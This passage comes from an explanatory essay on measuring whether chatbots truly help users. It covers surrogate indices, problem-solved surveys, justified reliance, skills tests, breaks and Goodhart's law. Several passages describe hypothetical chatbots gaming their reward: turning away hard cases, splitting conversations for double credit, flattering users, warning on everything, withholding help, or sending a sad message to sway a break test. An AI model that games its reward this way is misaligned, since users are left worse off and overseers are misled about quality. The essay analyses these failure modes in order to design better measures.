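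In practice the method has predicted usage fairly well. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts from 14 days of data with results after 63 days at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, which is less impressive given that roughly four-fifths of the changes had no significant effect after 63 days. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the forecasts, 79% also succeeded on the longer test, and these made up 65% of all the changes that succeeded on it. None of the changes that would have been launched turned out to harm the metric significantly.

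Netflix was predicting a daily average from the first two weeks of the same period, which make up 22% of it. Predicting loneliness from message counts would be much harder, and the company would first have to measure loneliness over the long term in enough people to learn the relationship. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted said it is often hard to improve on the short-run effect on the outcome itself. For the Spanish course, this suggests giving people a short speaking test after two weeks instead of forecasting from lesson counts.

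The index is also easy to game. One of those experts described finding that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and then sending everyone a notification every seven days. This raises engagement on day 7, but it no longer predicts engagement on day 60.

### Whether the problem was solved

Many uses of a chatbot have a clear outcome that can serve as a signal. If a tenant asks for help recovering a deposit, for example, the company could write a month later to ask whether they got it back.

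Asking users whether a chatbot solved their problem can give misleading results if the people it helped are more likely to reply. Suppose version A solves 60% of problems, and 20% of the people it helped reply, compared with 5% of those it didn't help. The company would calculate a success rate of 86%. Version B solves only 50% of problems, but it ends conversations so warmly that 40% of the people it helped reply, while the rate among the others is still 5%. Its apparent success rate would be 89%, so the company would pick the worse version. To avoid this, the company could choose a small random sample of users and keep contacting them until nearly all had answered. Where possible, it could instead check a record, such as whether the chatbot's code passed its tests.

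A chatbot trained on this signal might still learn to turn away difficult cases. If the company counted solved conversations instead of solved problems, the chatbot would also get double credit for splitting the tenant's letter across two conversations.

### Reliance, skills and breaks

A solved problem is evidence that relying on the chatbot was justified that time. To find out whether people rely on it for good reason in general, researchers can give volunteers a set of answers, some of them wrong, and see which ones they follow. A simple measure of justified reliance is

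$$J = P(\text{follow} \mid \text{answer right}) - P(\text{follow} \mid \text{answer wrong}).$$

Suppose two versions are both right 85% of the time, but the second flags its low-confidence answers. Users who reject an answer work on the problem themselves and get it right 60% of the time.

| | No warnings | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Users follow right answers | 90% | 88% |
| Users follow wrong answers | 80% | 40% |
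| Justified reliance $J$ | 10 points | 48 points |
| Users follow the chatbot overall | 88.5% | 80.8% |
| Users end up with the right answer | 83.4% | 86.3% |

A company that rewarded reliance would choose the version without warnings, even though people do better with warnings. Rewarding only the second row would be no better, because a chatbot could put a warning on everything. People would then ignore right answers too, and $J$ would stay low. But adding absurd mistakes that nobody believes would raise $J$, so a company would also have to track accuracy.

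Kirk and colleagues' trial contains a hint of unjustified reliance, since people relied more on the relationship-seeking chatbots without finding them significantly more helpful.

Relying on a chatbot can leave people less able to manage alone, even when the reliance is justified. A skills test could measure this by having users work without the chatbot for an hour and comparing them with a randomly chosen group who never had it. The test would detect cases where a student gets full marks for homework but fails the exam. It could also reward a chatbot for withholding help, which would frustrate a tenant who needs a legal letter but doesn't want to become good at writing them. The company should therefore test only skills that users have said they want to keep. Each person would provide only one score, months later, so the scores would be more useful for deciding whether to release a model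 than for training it on individual replies.

The last signal is whether people still want the product after a break from it. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016), people spent 24 hours without notifications on their phones. Twenty-two of them said they would keep some or all notifications off, and about 59% of those were still doing so two years later. A decision that lasts two years is good evidence of what someone wants, and these people had left their notifications on until the study.

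For a companion chatbot, a day might be too short. The widower could miss it most on the first night and feel relieved by the third week. The company could also bias the result by having the chatbot send him a sad message on the second day. Wanting something back also doesn't prove that it does any good. A student who gives up Instagram for a month will probably want it back if all her friends are still there.

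### What has been tried on chatbots

In 2025, researchers measured symptoms among Ash users, social health among Replika users and loneliness among ChatGPT users. None of these studies tested whether people relied less on the chatbot when it was wrong, or used its results as a reward. Hindsight ratings have been tested with people only on an assistant built for the trial, and CTRL-Rec recommends films.

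| Signal | When it arrives | How it can go wrong | Closest test on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey after use | Minutes to days | Flattery, convenient wording | Star ratings at Chai |
| Hindsight rating | At once if simulated, otherwise weeks | Simulator errors, options nobody tried | Experimental shopping assistant |
| Stated goal | Before use | Hidden controls, goals people don't follow | None, only a film recommender |
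| Long-run holdout | Months to years | Inherits the faults of whatever it measures | Chai's 30-day retention test |
| Surrogate index | One or two weeks | Early measure rises without the outcome | Chai's use of conversation length to screen for retention |
| Problem solved | Days to months | Easy cases, uneven replies | Symptoms of Ash users, without a control group |
| Justified reliance | Hours, with volunteers | Obvious errors added | Self-reported reliance only |
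| Skills without the system | Months | Withholding help | Social health of Replika users |
| Endorsement after a break | Weeks | Attachment, friends who still use it | None, only phones and Facebook |

Chai's experience is a warning about surrogates, since its longest conversations came with the smallest gain in retention.

### Whether every reward gets distorted

A sceptic can object that replacing usage with another signal is pointless because, according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people start optimising for it. Usage was a reasonable sign of quality before companies trained on it, and hindsight ratings may also stop being a good measure once companies train on them.

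The objection is right that no signal on the list is safe, but some distort more than others. Liang and colleagues trained two assistants on ratings from the same simulated shopper, and one left people far better off than the other. A signal is safer when a chatbot can do less to raise it without helping anyone, and when someone would quickly notice if it did.

Using several signals helps if they go wrong in different ways. Suppose each signal equals true quality plus an error that varies as much as quality does, and a company picks the highest-scoring of 100 candidates. With one signal, the winner's quality and error are each 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, on average. If the company averages two signals with unrelated errors, the winner's quality rises to 2.0 and the error in the average falls to 1.0. If both signals have the same error, the second adds nothing. Flattery may raise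 thumbs-up ratings, satisfaction survey scores and self-reported trust, so using all three may protect a company little more than using one. A decision score or an unaided test would add more.

A company can also treat some signals as limits. For instance, it could still choose the version that people use most, but only among versions that don't raise regret or lower unaided skills by more than a set amount. This prevents the trade between hearts and helpfulness that Meta's weighted sum allowed. Training would still push versions up to the limit, and perhaps past it in ways the measure doesn't detect. The company also needs a rule for unclear evidence. An 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.05 standard deviations requires about 6,300 people in each group, so a company that ran small tests and released whatever showed no significant harm would pass nearly everything. It would be safer to require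 evidence that any harm is below the limit, and to check the heaviest users separately.

The third reply is to keep some measurements out of training. Meta's internal conversations were a measurement of this kind, and they revealed the overfitting in version 12 of its character chatbot. Such an audit works only while nobody optimises for it. If a team runs the same audit on fifty candidates and releases the best, it is training on the audit by selection, just as OpenAI trained on return visits through its A/B tests. An outside auditor could change the questions each time and tell the company only whether a version had passed. The company would then learn at most one bit from each attempt, though with enough attempts it could still find a version that passed by luck.
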